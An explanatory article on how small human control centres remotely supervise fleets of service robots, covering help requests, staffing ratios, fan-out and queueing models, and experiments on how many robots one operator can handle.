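# Remote supervision of service robot fleets by small human control centres

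## How a control centre supports a fleet of robots

A service robot does useful work for people outside factory production, such as carrying meals along a pavement, scrubbing a station floor, patrolling a car park or refilling a shop's shelves. The international standards body ISO (2021) defines it more loosely as a robot that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". A service robot must have some autonomy. The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics* (2025) classes a manipulator that a person steers throughout as only a "robotic device". The federation also excludes self-driving passenger vehicles from its statistics because it regards them as part of the car industry, but it notes that delivery robots in public traffic face similar challenges. Robotaxis are therefore a useful comparison, and their remote staff are better documented.

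Few service robots work entirely without human help. Their own software moves them for most of the working day, and a remote operator helps when one cannot continue. The control centre is the room, or set of linked rooms, from which operators support robots at many sites. *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025), a study of delivery robots based on interviews with 15 people in the industry, describes typical equipment: camera feeds from each side of the robot, a map, a headset for talking to bystanders, and a keyboard or games controller for steering. One company's operators were spread across the United States to cover its time zones. Other operators work in a different country from their robots, which costs less but means the signal has to travel farther.

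### Why one person covers many robots

The main reason to have each operator supervise several robots is to spend less on wages. In Asplund's interview *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*, Rash divided the delivery-robot company's costs into fleet upkeep and labour for each trip, and said the labour was mostly remote operators. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an operator costs $20 an hour and each robot makes two deliveries an hour. Operator wages per delivery are then $10 with one robot per operator, $2.50 with four, $1 with ten, and 10 cents with a hundred. Most of the saving comes from the first few robots added, since going from one robot to four saves $7.50 a delivery and going from ten to a hundred saves only 90 cents.

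Some firms want each supervisor to oversee more robots. When SupplyChainBrain relayed a Wall Street Journal report on Serve Robotics, the company had one control-room supervisor for every four robots on the streets and hoped to have one for hundreds. Other firms struggle to find staff. *Restocking robots deployed in 300 Japanese convenience stores* (Oitzman, 2022) reports that the Japanese convenience-store chain FamilyMart cited a shrinking workforce when it adopted shelf-stocking robots, which Telexistence's staff help remotely if they fail.

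Delays increase when each operator supervises more robots. Rash gave the example of an operator with ten robots, one of which stalls and delays the other orders by five minutes. That is too long for hot food, and he expected a company in this position to be "refunding orders".

Remote supervision of service robots predates today's fleets. In 2009 a research group called Readybot described how its prototype kitchen robot handled difficult tasks such as opening a cabinet door. The robot sent a request, and a human supervisor chose a prepared script, adjusted one or wrote a new one. According to MIT Technology Review's *Teleoperated Design Revealed for Assistant Robots*, the software could handle one real robot and up to nine virtual ones. By January 2018 the delivery company Starship Technologies employed 100 operators, and its robots could cross a road unaided only half the time, as MIT Technology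 Review reported in *Why sidewalk delivery robots still need safety drivers too* (2018). Ali Kashani, then at the delivery platform Postmates and later a co-founder of Serve Robotics, objected when an interviewer called such help an admission that AI falls short. "That's a strategy, not an admission," he replied, according to VentureBeat's *Smooth teleoperator*. In April 2026 Starship claimed in *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* that its fleet of more than 3,000 robots made over 125,000 road crossings a day "without active human supervision". If so, nobody watches over each crossing, though a robot could still request help at the kerb.

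### Watching, or waiting for a call

Operators can monitor robots continuously, watching them all the time and noticing trouble themselves, or provide on-request support. With on-request support, they act only when a robot sends a help request, a message asking a person for information, approval or control. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) finds both arrangements in mature deployments and calls on-request support "manage-by-exception". *J3016* (2021), the driving automation vocabulary published by the standards body SAE International, explains the difference using a telephone, which a person can hear ring without having monitored it.

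Monitoring and on-request support have different weaknesses. An operator who watches the robots can notice a problem that a robot's software has missed, such as the robot straying into a private garden, but human attention is limited. *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem that people become less able to tell which robot most needs help as the number of robots rises. It describes a model trained on the choices people made with a few robots, which then picks the robot most in need of help among many. On-request support removes the need for the operator to search, but it relies on robots detecting their own trouble. If the software misses a fault, the robot sends no request and the operator does not check it.

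Many delivery companies monitor their robots by default, according to *Navigating the Last Mile*. The robotaxi company Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it does not. Some centres mix the two approaches. One interviewee in the delivery study described a hierarchical centre, where an observer only watches, an operator above the observer acts, and a shift manager oversees both. Another described a flat one, where a single person looks after seven robots and receives their alerts directly. In *HELP* (2026), a set-up for training robots, a worker beside the machines or a predictive model flags a robot that needs rescue, and the system sends the robot's camera feed to a remote colleague who only steers. Such specialists can concentrate on one job, but every incident requires an extra handover. The delivery interviews were not enough to determine which structure works better.

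### The ladder of help

Answering a question is the kind of help that takes an operator the least effort. In an example from SAE International, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A person looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

Approving a plan demands slightly more of the operator. The robot has worked out what to do and waits for a "go", for example at a complicated T-junction. The operator has to judge whether the plan is sound at that moment, and an approval that was correct when given can become wrong as traffic changes. At the next level of involvement, the operator supplies the plan, either by pointing to a destination on a map or by drawing the robot's exact path. This requires a sense of which gaps the robot fits through and which kerbs it can climb.

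All of this is remote assistance, in which the operator gives information or advice and the robot still decides how to move. In teleoperation, called remote driving for road vehicles, the operator controls the movement directly. This demands much more of the control centre, because it takes one person's full attention throughout the manoeuvre and requires video that arrives quickly and smoothly. An interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* explained that companies building robots for commercial service fit as few sensors as they can and will not add sensors or relay equipment just to allow remote steering. Another pointed out that remote drivers must concentrate harder because they lack hearing and bodily sensation.

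The last form of help is a site visit, which a robot needs when it has tipped over, run out of battery or lost its connection. Escalation means passing a problem to someone with more authority, skill or physical access, and operators do not always do it in the right order. One interviewee complained that many operators call a technician too soon because the troubleshooting script takes a long time and they get frustrated. Rules can also require a more involved form of help where a simpler one would do. In some places, for example, an operator must take control at every road crossing, even when the road is empty.

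Outside this ladder, terms vary in meaning. SAE International avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently. The British standards body BSI (2023) defines remote operations as "monitoring, assistance and/or driving", so a company's reported number of "remote operators" does not show which of these tasks they do.

### One help request, step by step

In this example, a delivery robot comes across a fallen electric scooter on a narrow pavement. The durations below are invented, but the order of events is typical of on-request support.

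| Step | Seconds | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| The robot detects the scooter and finds no way round it | 8 | Robot |
| The robot makes a safe stop | 2 | Robot |
| The help request travels to the control centre | 0.15 | Latency |
| The request waits for a free operator | 40 | Queueing |
| An operator opens the robot's view | 3 | Human |
| The operator works out what is in the way and where there is room | 12 | Human |
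| The operator draws a path | 10 | Human |
| The path travels to the robot | 0.15 | Latency |
| The robot checks the path and moves off | 5 | Robot |
| The operator logs the event | 15 | Human |

The robot stays stopped for about 70 seconds. The operator spends 40 seconds on the request, including 15 after the robot has left. More than half of the robot's delay is time spent in the queue. A faster network or a better-trained operator would not remove this wait directly, but handling every request more quickly would shorten the queue.

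The safe stop comes early because it leaves time for the steps that follow. In the remote-assistance guidance of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, AVSC (2023), conditions that the driving system was not designed for are "triggers". When one occurs, the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, and the vehicle can request help. "Minimal risk condition" is the road-vehicle term for a safe stop, which SAE International defines as "a stable, stopped condition". The vehicle may halt in its path or first move out of the traffic. How safe the stop is depends on where it happens. A robot that halts beside a wall causes little inconvenience, but one that gets stuck halfway over a crossing, as an interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* recalled, stops all the traffic. Some systems ask for help earlier and keep working on the problem while they wait. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024)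 describes cars that do this and often no longer need the answer.

In some centres, an administrator sees all the queued requests on one screen and assigns them to operators, while in others software does this. Either way, the manager faces a trade-off between operator utilisation (the share of time on duty spent handling vehicles) and waiting time. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) describes this trade-off for remotely driven lorries. With fewer operators than vehicles, each operator's utilisation rises, but vehicles wait longer.

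Human time is hard to shorten because operators need time to understand the scene after they open a robot's view. They haven't seen how the robot got there, and they have often just been helping a different robot in a different street. One expert in *Navigating the Last Mile* remarked that gaining control of a device "doesn't mean I understand the situation". The operator at first lacks situation awareness, a grasp of what surrounds the robot, what it means and what will happen next. Recorded video helps, and Waymo lets its staff rewind the camera feeds.

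Latency accounts for only 0.3 of the 70 seconds in the table, though the live picture also takes a fraction of a second to arrive. Latency matters far more in teleoperation because it delays every correction. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from those abroad. At four miles an hour, the speed MIT Technology Review gave for Starship's delivery robots, a robot on the faster link would travel about half a metre between the camera capturing a hazard and a correction arriving, even if the operator reacted instantly. On the slower link, it would travel nearly a metre.

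If the drawn path fails, the operator may take over and steer. The switch to operator control is called the takeover, and the switch back to the robot is called the handback. If steering also fails, the problem goes to a field team, where it enters a new queue. The log could also help other robots. *Navigating the Last Mile* proposes that once an operator has shown one robot a way round an obstacle, the next robot to reach the same spot could use it. That would reduce the number of requests and shorten everyone's wait.

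### What "robots per operator" counts

Companies like to summarise all this in one figure, the staffing ratio. For example, a firm might own 120 robots and employ 40 operators. At a busy hour, 80 robots are working, and the rest are charging, under repair or in reserve. Ten operators are on duty, and the others are on different shifts, on days off, on leave or in training.

| | Per operator employed (40) | Per operator on duty (10) |
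|---|---|---|
| Robots owned (120) | 3 | 12 |
| Robots working (80) | 2 | 8 |

The firm could truthfully advertise any of four ratios of robots to operators, depending on whether it counts robots owned or working, and operators employed or on duty. The largest ratio is six times the smallest. The number of robots working per operator on duty, here eight, is most closely related to how long a robot waits for help. An accountant who wants the wage bill per robot would use the number of robots owned per operator employed, which is three.

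Published ratios of robots to staff don't all count the same things. Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles owned per agent on duty. The ratio for vehicles in operation is lower unless the entire fleet was out. Serve Robotics' ratio of four to one appears to compare working robots with supervisors on duty. An interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* said that three delivery robots per person was usual and that Starship had about seven. This was his impression of the market, and another interviewee's company had until recently kept one operator for each robot.

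All these figures leave out people who work outside the control centre. The fieldwork in *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found staff quietly walking behind "autonomous" delivery robots for the whole route, and café workers loading the robots, splitting large orders between robots and sorting out faults. If ten such attendants accompanied the invented fleet, its 80 working robots would depend on 20 people, which would reduce the ratio from eight robots per person to four.

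The same ratio describes different work in different centres. An operator responsible for eight robots watches all eight at once under continuous monitoring, but under on-request support may see none of them for an hour and then get three requests at once. In the freight simulation, the best ratio depended on the number of vehicles, their operating hours and the level of service the customer required, so a ratio that suits one fleet may not suit another.

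## What mathematical models say about staffing

The number of operators a fleet needs depends on how often its robots need help and how long an operator spends on each problem. The simplest models use these two quantities to calculate how many robots one operator can supervise. Others also calculate how long a stuck robot will wait. To use any of these models, a company has to measure the request rate and handling time on its own robots.

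### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below a chosen minimum. In their example, a robot crossing a field of trees and rocks drives in a straight line until it meets an obstacle, then stops. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get the robot working properly again. They prefer the term "interaction effort" because most of the work is thinking, which is hard to time.

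Each robot goes through a cycle of working alone and then being helped. The share of the operator's time that it takes up is therefore its interaction time divided by the length of the whole cycle. Dividing the operator's full attention by that share gives the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot runs for 60 minutes between problems and each problem takes an operator 2 minutes. Each robot then needs the operator for 2 minutes in every 62, or 3.2% of the operator's time, so the fan-out is 31, with 30 robots working while the operator helps the other one. Doubling the neglect time to two hours or halving the interaction time to one minute would raise the fan-out to 61.

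A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. In Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004), people guided simulated robots through mazes, and cutting the speed of the simplest robots to a third raised their fan-out from 0.9 to 2.5. A delivery company could improve its staffing ratio by slowing its robots, even though each robot would deliver fewer meals.

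Neglect time was also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first placed a robot at random, gave it a random goal and timed how long it kept making progress. This overestimated how long people would leave it alone, because users stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming and gave shorter goals to robots they distrusted. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. They divided activity time by interaction time to get the fan-out.

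Olsen and Wood tested this version with three types of simulated robot that shared one set of controls. Average fan-out ranged from 1.5 for the simplest type to 5.1 for the type that planned its own route, and reached 9.1 for that type in mazes with fewer obstacles. The interaction effort implied by the equation was about the same for all three types, as expected with shared controls. This supports the equation only indirectly, because they calculated the effort from the equation instead of timing it. The pattern also did not hold when fan-out was close to one.

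Interaction time tends to grow with the fleet. Besides solving the problem and entering a command, the operator has to choose which robot to help and work out what it was doing. Both take longer with more robots in more varied situations. A company that times its staff while they look after one robot and puts the result into the formula will probably overestimate how many robots each person can handle.

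### Waiting for attention

The fan-out formula assumes that robots take turns, each running into trouble just as the operator finishes with another. In practice two robots often need help at once, and the second has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this wait to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

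An average wait of one minute would reduce the delivery robot's fan-out from 31 to 21, and two minutes would reduce it to 16.

Cummings and Mitchell distinguish between a robot waiting in a queue while the operator helps another robot and a robot waiting because the operator has not noticed its problem. They measured both kinds of wait in a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four military drones. The average wait was 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds for an unnoticed problem. When they included these waits in the formula, the predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% fall was for software that acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it. Only three people used each version of the software, so these percentages are rough.

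The revised formula probably overcounts waiting time when robots queue for a busy operator, because it counts the same minutes once for the robot being helped and again for the robot in the queue. Waits caused by unnoticed problems are different, because the operator may have had time to help. Cummings and Mitchell present their result as a conservative upper limit, not a forecast. The formula also requires the wait to be measured first, whereas a control centre manager usually wants to predict the wait for a given number of staff.

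### One hundred robots and a queue

Queueing theory can predict how long a robot's request will wait for an operator. The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang developed its basic formulas for telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century, and call centres still use the one called Erlang C. It assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, that many take a short time to handle and a few take a long time, and that they wait in order of arrival until an operator is free.

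Take an invented fleet of 100 working robots that each send one help request an hour, with an average handling time of 2 minutes. That makes 200 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 3.33 operators busy all the time. Call this workload *a* and the number of operators on duty *c*. The chance that a new request has to wait is

chance of waiting = X ÷ (S + X)

where X = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a), and S is the sum of aᵏ ÷ k! for every whole number k from 0 to c − 1. The mean wait is then

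mean wait = chance of waiting × handling time ÷ (c − a)

With five operators, X is 10.3 and S is 21.2, so the chance of waiting is 0.327. Multiplying this by 120 seconds and dividing by the spare capacity of 1.67 gives a mean wait of 23.5 seconds. The table gives the results for other numbers of operators.

| Operators on duty | Working robots per operator on duty | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Mean wait, all requests | Mean wait, those that wait |
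|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 83% | 66% | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 20 | 67% | 33% | 24 seconds | 72 seconds |
| 6 | 17 | 56% | 15% | 7 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Two separate teams of 3 | 17 | 56% | 30% | 27 seconds | 90 seconds |

Based on fan-out alone, this fleet would need 3.2 operators, which a manager might round up to four. Four can handle the work, but robots wait as long for an operator as the operator takes to help them. One request in eight waits more than five minutes, which Zach Rash of Coco Robotics considered too long for hot food. A fifth operator cuts the mean wait by 80%. A sixth cuts it by another 17 seconds, which may not be worth another wage unless the robots tend to stop in bad places.

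Delays rise steeply as spare capacity runs out, because the formula for the mean wait divides by spare capacity. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* shows a similar pattern for remotely driven lorries. Labour was 40% more efficient with 0.6 remote drivers per lorry than with one each, but losses from delay rose steeply when the ratio fell below 0.6. In this simulation, a remote driver steers the lorry throughout a trip, so the saving comes mostly from the gaps between trips.

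Some of the operators' idle time keeps the wait short and may also help the staff, though low utilisation can look wasteful to whoever pays the wages. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in a simulation that operators who share a group of robots may be more effective below their maximum capacity, and Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people's performance dropped significantly above 70% utilisation. With four operators, utilisation in the example would be above 70%.

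### Why it helps to pool sites

The last row of the table has the same 100 robots and six operators as the row above it, but splits them into two separate teams, each with three operators and 50 robots. The mean wait rises from 7 seconds to 27 because one team sometimes has a queue while the other has an idle operator. In a shared control centre, or in linked rooms that share one queue, that operator would take the next request.

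Pooling staff saves more for small sites than for large ones. In *Beyond safety drivers*, Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) estimated how many remote drivers American cities would need at peak hours if a tenth of their vehicles were driverless. They assumed that the automation would give up control (a "disengagement") once every 11,000 miles and that each case would take a remote driver ten minutes. New York would need 103 remote drivers and Phoenix 43, which is only 2.4 times the staff for three times the traffic. They conclude that separate centres for each company would employ more people in total than a central service.

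The staff numbers themselves are less useful for a robot fleet. A disengagement is not the same as a help request, since a vehicle that requests help while still driving itself may not record a disengagement. The paper's claim that one remote driver could replace about 14,840 human drivers comes from dividing the miles per remote driver by the miles an average American drives in a year, so the figure is not the number of vehicles on the road per operator on duty.

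Pooling has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. The formula treats all operators as equally able to help any robot, but an operator who normally covers one city may need longer to understand a street in another. If operators in the combined centre took 3 minutes per request instead of 2, the workload would rise from 3.33 operators to 5. The mean wait with six operators would then be about 106 seconds, longer than with the two separate teams. Linked centres may also share a software fault or network failure that would have affected only one centre if they were separate.

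### When the request rate triples

Suppose heavy rain makes each working robot send three requests an hour instead of one. One hundred working robots would then send 300 requests an hour, but six operators who can each handle 30 an hour can handle only 180. Erlang C gives no finite answer here because it assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue becomes.

In a real fleet, the queue eventually stops growing because stopped robots send no new requests. It levels off when the robots still working send only as many requests as the operators can handle. If each working robot sends three requests an hour and the operators can handle 180 an hour, about 60 robots keep working and 40 stand still. Operators are helping six of those 40, and the other 34 wait about 11 minutes each. Engineers apply the same reasoning, known as the "machine repair" model, to a few mechanics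 who look after many machines.

The request log would understate the disruption. Each working robot has problems three times as often as usual, but the centre receives only about 80% more requests because 40 robots cannot send any. The operators are fully occupied and clear more cases per hour than on any normal day. A manager who looked only at completed requests might conclude that the centre was doing well.

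The same effect shortens the waits in the earlier table, if "one request an hour" means one per hour of working time. The machine repair model gives mean waits of about 67 seconds with four operators, 17 with five and 5 with six. Erlang C therefore somewhat overestimates waits for a fixed fleet on a normal day, especially when the centre is short-staffed.

A daily average can hide the surge. If it rains for one hour of a 12-hour day, the average rate rises only from 1 request per robot per hour to 1.17. At that rate, Erlang C predicts a mean wait of 15 seconds with six operators. But during the hour of rain, about 27 robots have stopped after 20 minutes and 38 by the end, when the wait approaches 11 minutes. The queue takes roughly 20 minutes to clear after the rain stops.

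A recent estimate of operator workload shows how much an average can leave out. Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, describe a way of training robot arms to do difficult tasks, such as fitting a disk over a rod. The arms reset their own workspace after each attempt, and a person steps in when a reset fails. From measurements of one robot, Qiao and colleagues calculated how busy a person would be with ten:

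utilisation = number of robots × intervention time ÷ running time

For the test-tube task, one robot needed 42 seconds of help during 1,365 seconds of running, so ten robots would occupy the person for 30.8% of the time. The figure was 8.5% for the disk task and between 22% and 24% for the other two tasks. The remaining time may not mean that one person could supervise more robots, because Qiao and colleagues did not run ten robots together, and they warn that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". Even if the test-tube robots needed help at random moments, more than a quarter of their requests would reach a person who was already busy.

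*Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006) separates studies of the average demand on an operator's attention from studies of simultaneous demands, which cause bottlenecks. Fan-out and utilisation describe average demand, so neither is enough to choose a staffing ratio.

### Robots that cannot wait

The models so far rely on the robot being able to stop and wait. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) is about a driverless car that cannot do this because it is joining a motorway. In the paper's model, a remote supervisor takes control when both the joining car and a car already on the motorway could reach the merging point within a few seconds. If no supervisor is free at that moment, the car merges without one.

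They use Erlang's loss formula, usually called Erlang B, which has no queue. With a workload of *a* and *k* supervisors, the share of requests that nobody answers is

unanswered share = (aᵏ ÷ k!) ÷ (sum of aⁱ ÷ i! for i from 0 to k)

The formula gives very different staff numbers from Erlang C for the invented fleet on a normal day. With six operators, 7% of requests would go unanswered. Answering 99.9% of requests immediately would take 11 operators, or one for every nine working robots. Hickert and colleagues consider reliability as high as 99.9999%, which would take 16 operators. A safe stop therefore saves a lot of labour, if the robot is safe where it stops. A robot halfway across a road often isn't, so a delivery company might need to staff for road crossings separately from other requests.

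Hickert and colleagues found that reducing the need for help did more than adding supervisors. If driverless cars on the motorway shared their planned paths, a joining car would not have to assume the worst about where they might go. If they also made room for it, the need for supervision could fall by orders of magnitude, and each supervisor could cover more cars as driverless cars became more common. Delivery robots from one company could cooperate similarly, for example by agreeing which goes first along a narrow stretch of pavement. The motorway analysis assumes a single lane and freely flowing traffic. It also counts a merge as supervised when a person is available, even if that person makes a mistake.

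### Requests that arrive together

The assumption that requests are independent is the weakest one for a robot fleet. Robots in one city share weather, a mobile network, a map and software, and one stuck robot can block the next. Suppose the 100 robots still send 100 requests an hour, but the requests arrive in 20 groups of five. The work still occupies 3.33 operators on average, and six are still on duty. The mean wait rises from 7 seconds to about a minute, because on average fewer than three operators are free when five requests arrive.

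*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models requests that arrive in groups. In its motivating example, a car that predicts trouble sends a description of its current state to the control centre. Software there simulates several possible futures and passes them to many operators at once, so that their answers are ready before the car needs them. One car can therefore occupy many operators. The model also covers groups with other causes, and it allows the times between groups to be correlated and to change over the day.

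Daw and colleagues show that when requests arrive in large groups, the queue rises suddenly with each group and then drains gradually, like a reservoir after a storm. The centre needs enough staff for the peaks, even if the average load is low. A manager sets an acceptable chance of exceeding the centre's capacity and then finds the number of operators that meets it. That number depends on whether every request in a group must get help immediately or only some of them.

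Daw and colleagues still found remote support much more efficient than a safety driver in every car. A safety driver attends to only one car all day, however, so remote staff who share many cars can easily be more efficient. The estimates by Hampshire and colleagues better show how many extra staff are needed when requests arrive in clusters. New York's staff requirement rose from 103 with ordinary arrivals to 122 with "highly bursty" ones, an increase of 18%. Phoenix's rose from 43 to 54, or 26%, so the smaller centre needed a proportionally larger increase.

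Even these models may understate the surge in requests when one event stops most of a fleet, as a power cut in San Francisco stopped many of Waymo's robotaxis. If all 100 robots in the example needed help at once, six operators would free three a minute, and the last robot would wait about half an hour. Twelve operators would halve that time. Few companies would pay twelve people to be ready for a rare event when five are enough on most days, so most need another plan, such as staff on call or robots that can resolve the shared problem themselves.

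### Handling times and silent failures

The wait depends on both the average and the spread of handling times. In the example, suppose nine requests in ten take 1 minute and the tenth takes 11. The average is still 2 minutes, but by a standard approximation the mean wait with five operators rises from 24 seconds to about 38. Hickert and colleagues acknowledge that the usual assumption about handling times has the opposite problem, because it allows for implausibly short cases when a real one "rarely takes zero time". If every case took exactly 2 minutes, the wait would be roughly half the Erlang C figure.

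An increase in the average handling time does more damage. With four operators, an increase from 2 to 2.4 minutes would take up all their time, and the queue in the Erlang C model would grow without limit. Handling is also likely to slow down when requests increase, since bad weather makes scenes harder to read and tired operators take longer. If the rain that tripled the requests also lengthened each case to 3 minutes, six operators could clear only 120 requests an hour, and about 60 of the 100 robots would stand still instead of 40.

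All the queueing models count only robots that request help. Suppose that one stuck robot in 50 does not detect that it is stuck and stands for 30 minutes until somebody notices. This adds an average of 36 seconds of delay per incident, which is more than the mean wait with five operators. Extra staff would not shorten this delay unless some of them were watching the robots. A robot that keeps moving after a mistake adds no waiting time, although it may do more harm than one that stops. Neither kind of robot appears in the request log, so a company that estimates its workload from the log will omit both.

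## Experiments on how many robots one person can supervise

Queueing formulas treat an operator's handling time as fixed. Experiments test whether it stays the same as operators supervise more robots, and record what operators overlook. Much of the evidence comes from research groups in Pittsburgh, where volunteers who had never controlled robots searched a simulated office building for disaster victims. The ratios in these studies are working robots per operator on duty. Rescue differs from service work, but both involve watching many camera feeds, freeing stuck robots and noticing things the software misses.

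### From four robots to twelve

Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, gave operators 4, 8 or 12 robots. An operator with the full task had to direct each robot through the building, spot victims in its video and mark them on a map. Performance improved between four and eight robots, then declined between eight and twelve. With every increase in team size, workload rose and performance per robot fell. Even the move from four to eight therefore had drawbacks, which would matter more to a company with expensive robots than to one with expensive staff.

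*Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) compared people who both explored and looked for victims with people who only explored and people who only looked for victims, without having to navigate. With 12 robots, people doing the full task found only half as many victims as those who only searched, but they explored about as much ground as those who only explored. Navigation was using up their time, so Wang and colleagues recommended automating it first.

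Lee and colleagues suggest a limit of 8 to 12 robots for "direct human control", in which a person tells every robot where to go. Service robots already do most of their own navigation, so this limit is a poor guide to a delivery fleet whose operators direct a robot only when it is stuck.

*Scaling effects for synchronous vs. asynchronous video in multi-robot search* (2009) compared live video with video that operators did not have to watch live, which the researchers hoped would ease the load on people with larger teams. Live video gave slightly more accurate victim locations, but overall performance was very similar for the two types of video with 4, 8 and 12 robots.

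### When the robots find their own way

In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien tested the effect of automating navigation. Sixty people worked in pairs, each pair sharing 24 robots for 25 minutes. Half of the pairs set their robots' paths, while the other half let the robots plan their own paths and steered only to free robots that got stuck.

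| Average per pair | Operators set the paths | Robots planned their own paths |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Area explored | 639 m² | 730 m² |
| Victims seen by a camera but not marked | 43 | 70 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 19 seconds | 31 seconds |

The pairs who set the paths could not keep all 24 robots busy. On average, nearly eight robots received directions only once, and about four never received any. The self-navigating robots moved almost constantly. The pairs supervising them found more victims because the robots covered more ground; the number found per square metre was the same. But the extra movement also brought more victims into view than the operators could deal with. The count of missed victims probably includes some several times, since a victim could appear on more than one camera.

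Marking took longer with self-navigating robots, perhaps because the operator had not steered the robot there and had to work out where it was. Lewis, Lee and Chien (2011), in *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, warn that automated path planning may weaken situation awareness. If delivery operators react the same way, better navigation software would mean fewer help requests, but each would take longer to handle. A company would have to measure handling times again after a major software update.

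These experiments also compared pairs of operators who shared all their robots with pairs who divided them. The queueing models favoured sharing, but the laboratory results are less clear. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009) gave two operators either 12 robots each or a "call center" pool of 24. The pairs who divided the robots covered slightly more ground but found no more victims. Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, also found no overall difference in performance, but people who shared the robots reported less effort and frustration. When robots were shared, one operator could catch what the other missed, and the stronger operator could take on more of the work.

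Sharing probably helped so little because the operators were never idle. An operator with no robot to help still had a dozen or more video feeds to search. The results are therefore more relevant to centres that monitor robots continuously than to those that provide support on request.

### Real robots, and swarms of a hundred

In *MOSAIC*, Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested a team of real robots, which need their software debugged during a task more often than simulated ones do. One operator, with no direct view of the robots, supervised a mock search for minerals on the Moon, held in a snowy Swiss quarry. Water had damaged one of the five robots earlier in the campaign, so four took part in the final 40-minute run.

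The operator spent 31.4% of the time steering, 27.3% monitoring and 19.5% troubleshooting, for a total of 78.2%. That is above the 70% at which performance dropped in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite, even though the robots ran without hands-on help for 86% of their time. The fan-out formula counts only the time spent steering and fixing robots, so it gives a fan-out of about seven for a robot that needs help the other 14% of the time. It leaves out the time this operator spent monitoring. At the same rate of steering and troubleshooting per robot, a sixth working robot would have pushed the operator's workload past 100%, even without any extra monitoring.

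One robot caused much of the operator's work because a software and network fault stopped it from running its autonomous program. It needed steering for 17% of the mission, compared with 0.1% for the robot that needed the least. The count of one operator excludes the geologists at a second station, who chose where to take measurements, and the safety staff in the quarry.

The American defence research agency DARPA tested much higher ratios in its OFFSET programme. In field exercises, a single "swarm commander" directed roughly 100 small aircraft and ground vehicles around military training towns. Julie Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload from body sensors. It often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions.

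In OFFSET, the commander chose a ready-made tactic, such as surveying a building, rather than attending to each vehicle, and the software assigned vehicles to carry it out. If one vehicle failed, another could take its place and the mission could still succeed. A delivery company cannot abandon a stuck robot so easily, because the robot is carrying a particular customer's order and may be blocking the pavement. The OFFSET results show that one person can direct 100 machines towards a shared goal, which is a different job from helping 100 robots with separate errands.

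### Robots that talk to customers

Experiments with robots that greet and guide people in public places come closer to service work. *Simultaneous teleoperation of multiple social robots* (2008) describes a system, built by Japanese researchers, in which one operator controls up to four talking robots at once, handling one while monitoring the others. *Teleoperation of Multiple Social Robots* (Glas, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) explains that this requires "auditory multitasking". Following two conversations at once is much harder than glancing across several video feeds, and a customer notices a silence within seconds.

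Their main remedy was to keep the robots from needing help at the same time. Under "proactive timing control", a robot approaching a difficult part of a conversation while the operator is busy can prolong the easy part before it. Glas, Kanda and Ishiguro also built a model for ranking the robots' demands and tried it in a shopping arcade. It combined conversations, which need immediate attention, with navigation problems that can wait.

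Zheng and colleagues (2013) applied the idea to moving robots. They found that people tolerated a slow robot better if it talked to them on the way. A robot heading for a place where it might need supervision could therefore slow down and chat until the operator was free. They tested the system in a shopping mall.

These robots make their requests less random, so fewer arrive at once. That could reduce waiting without extra staff or faster operators. A delivery robot could do something similar by slowing down before a difficult crossing when all the operators are busy. But four robots per operator is a small fleet, and a robot can stretch a conversation for half a minute but not for the 11-minute queue in the earlier example of heavy rain.

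### What goes wrong first

Operators with too much to do tend to neglect some robots entirely, like the four that never received directions. When robots can keep moving on their own, missed events become the bigger problem, as the rise from 43 misses to 70 suggests. Queues and inattention both delay responses, but in Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, inattention caused much longer delays than queues did.

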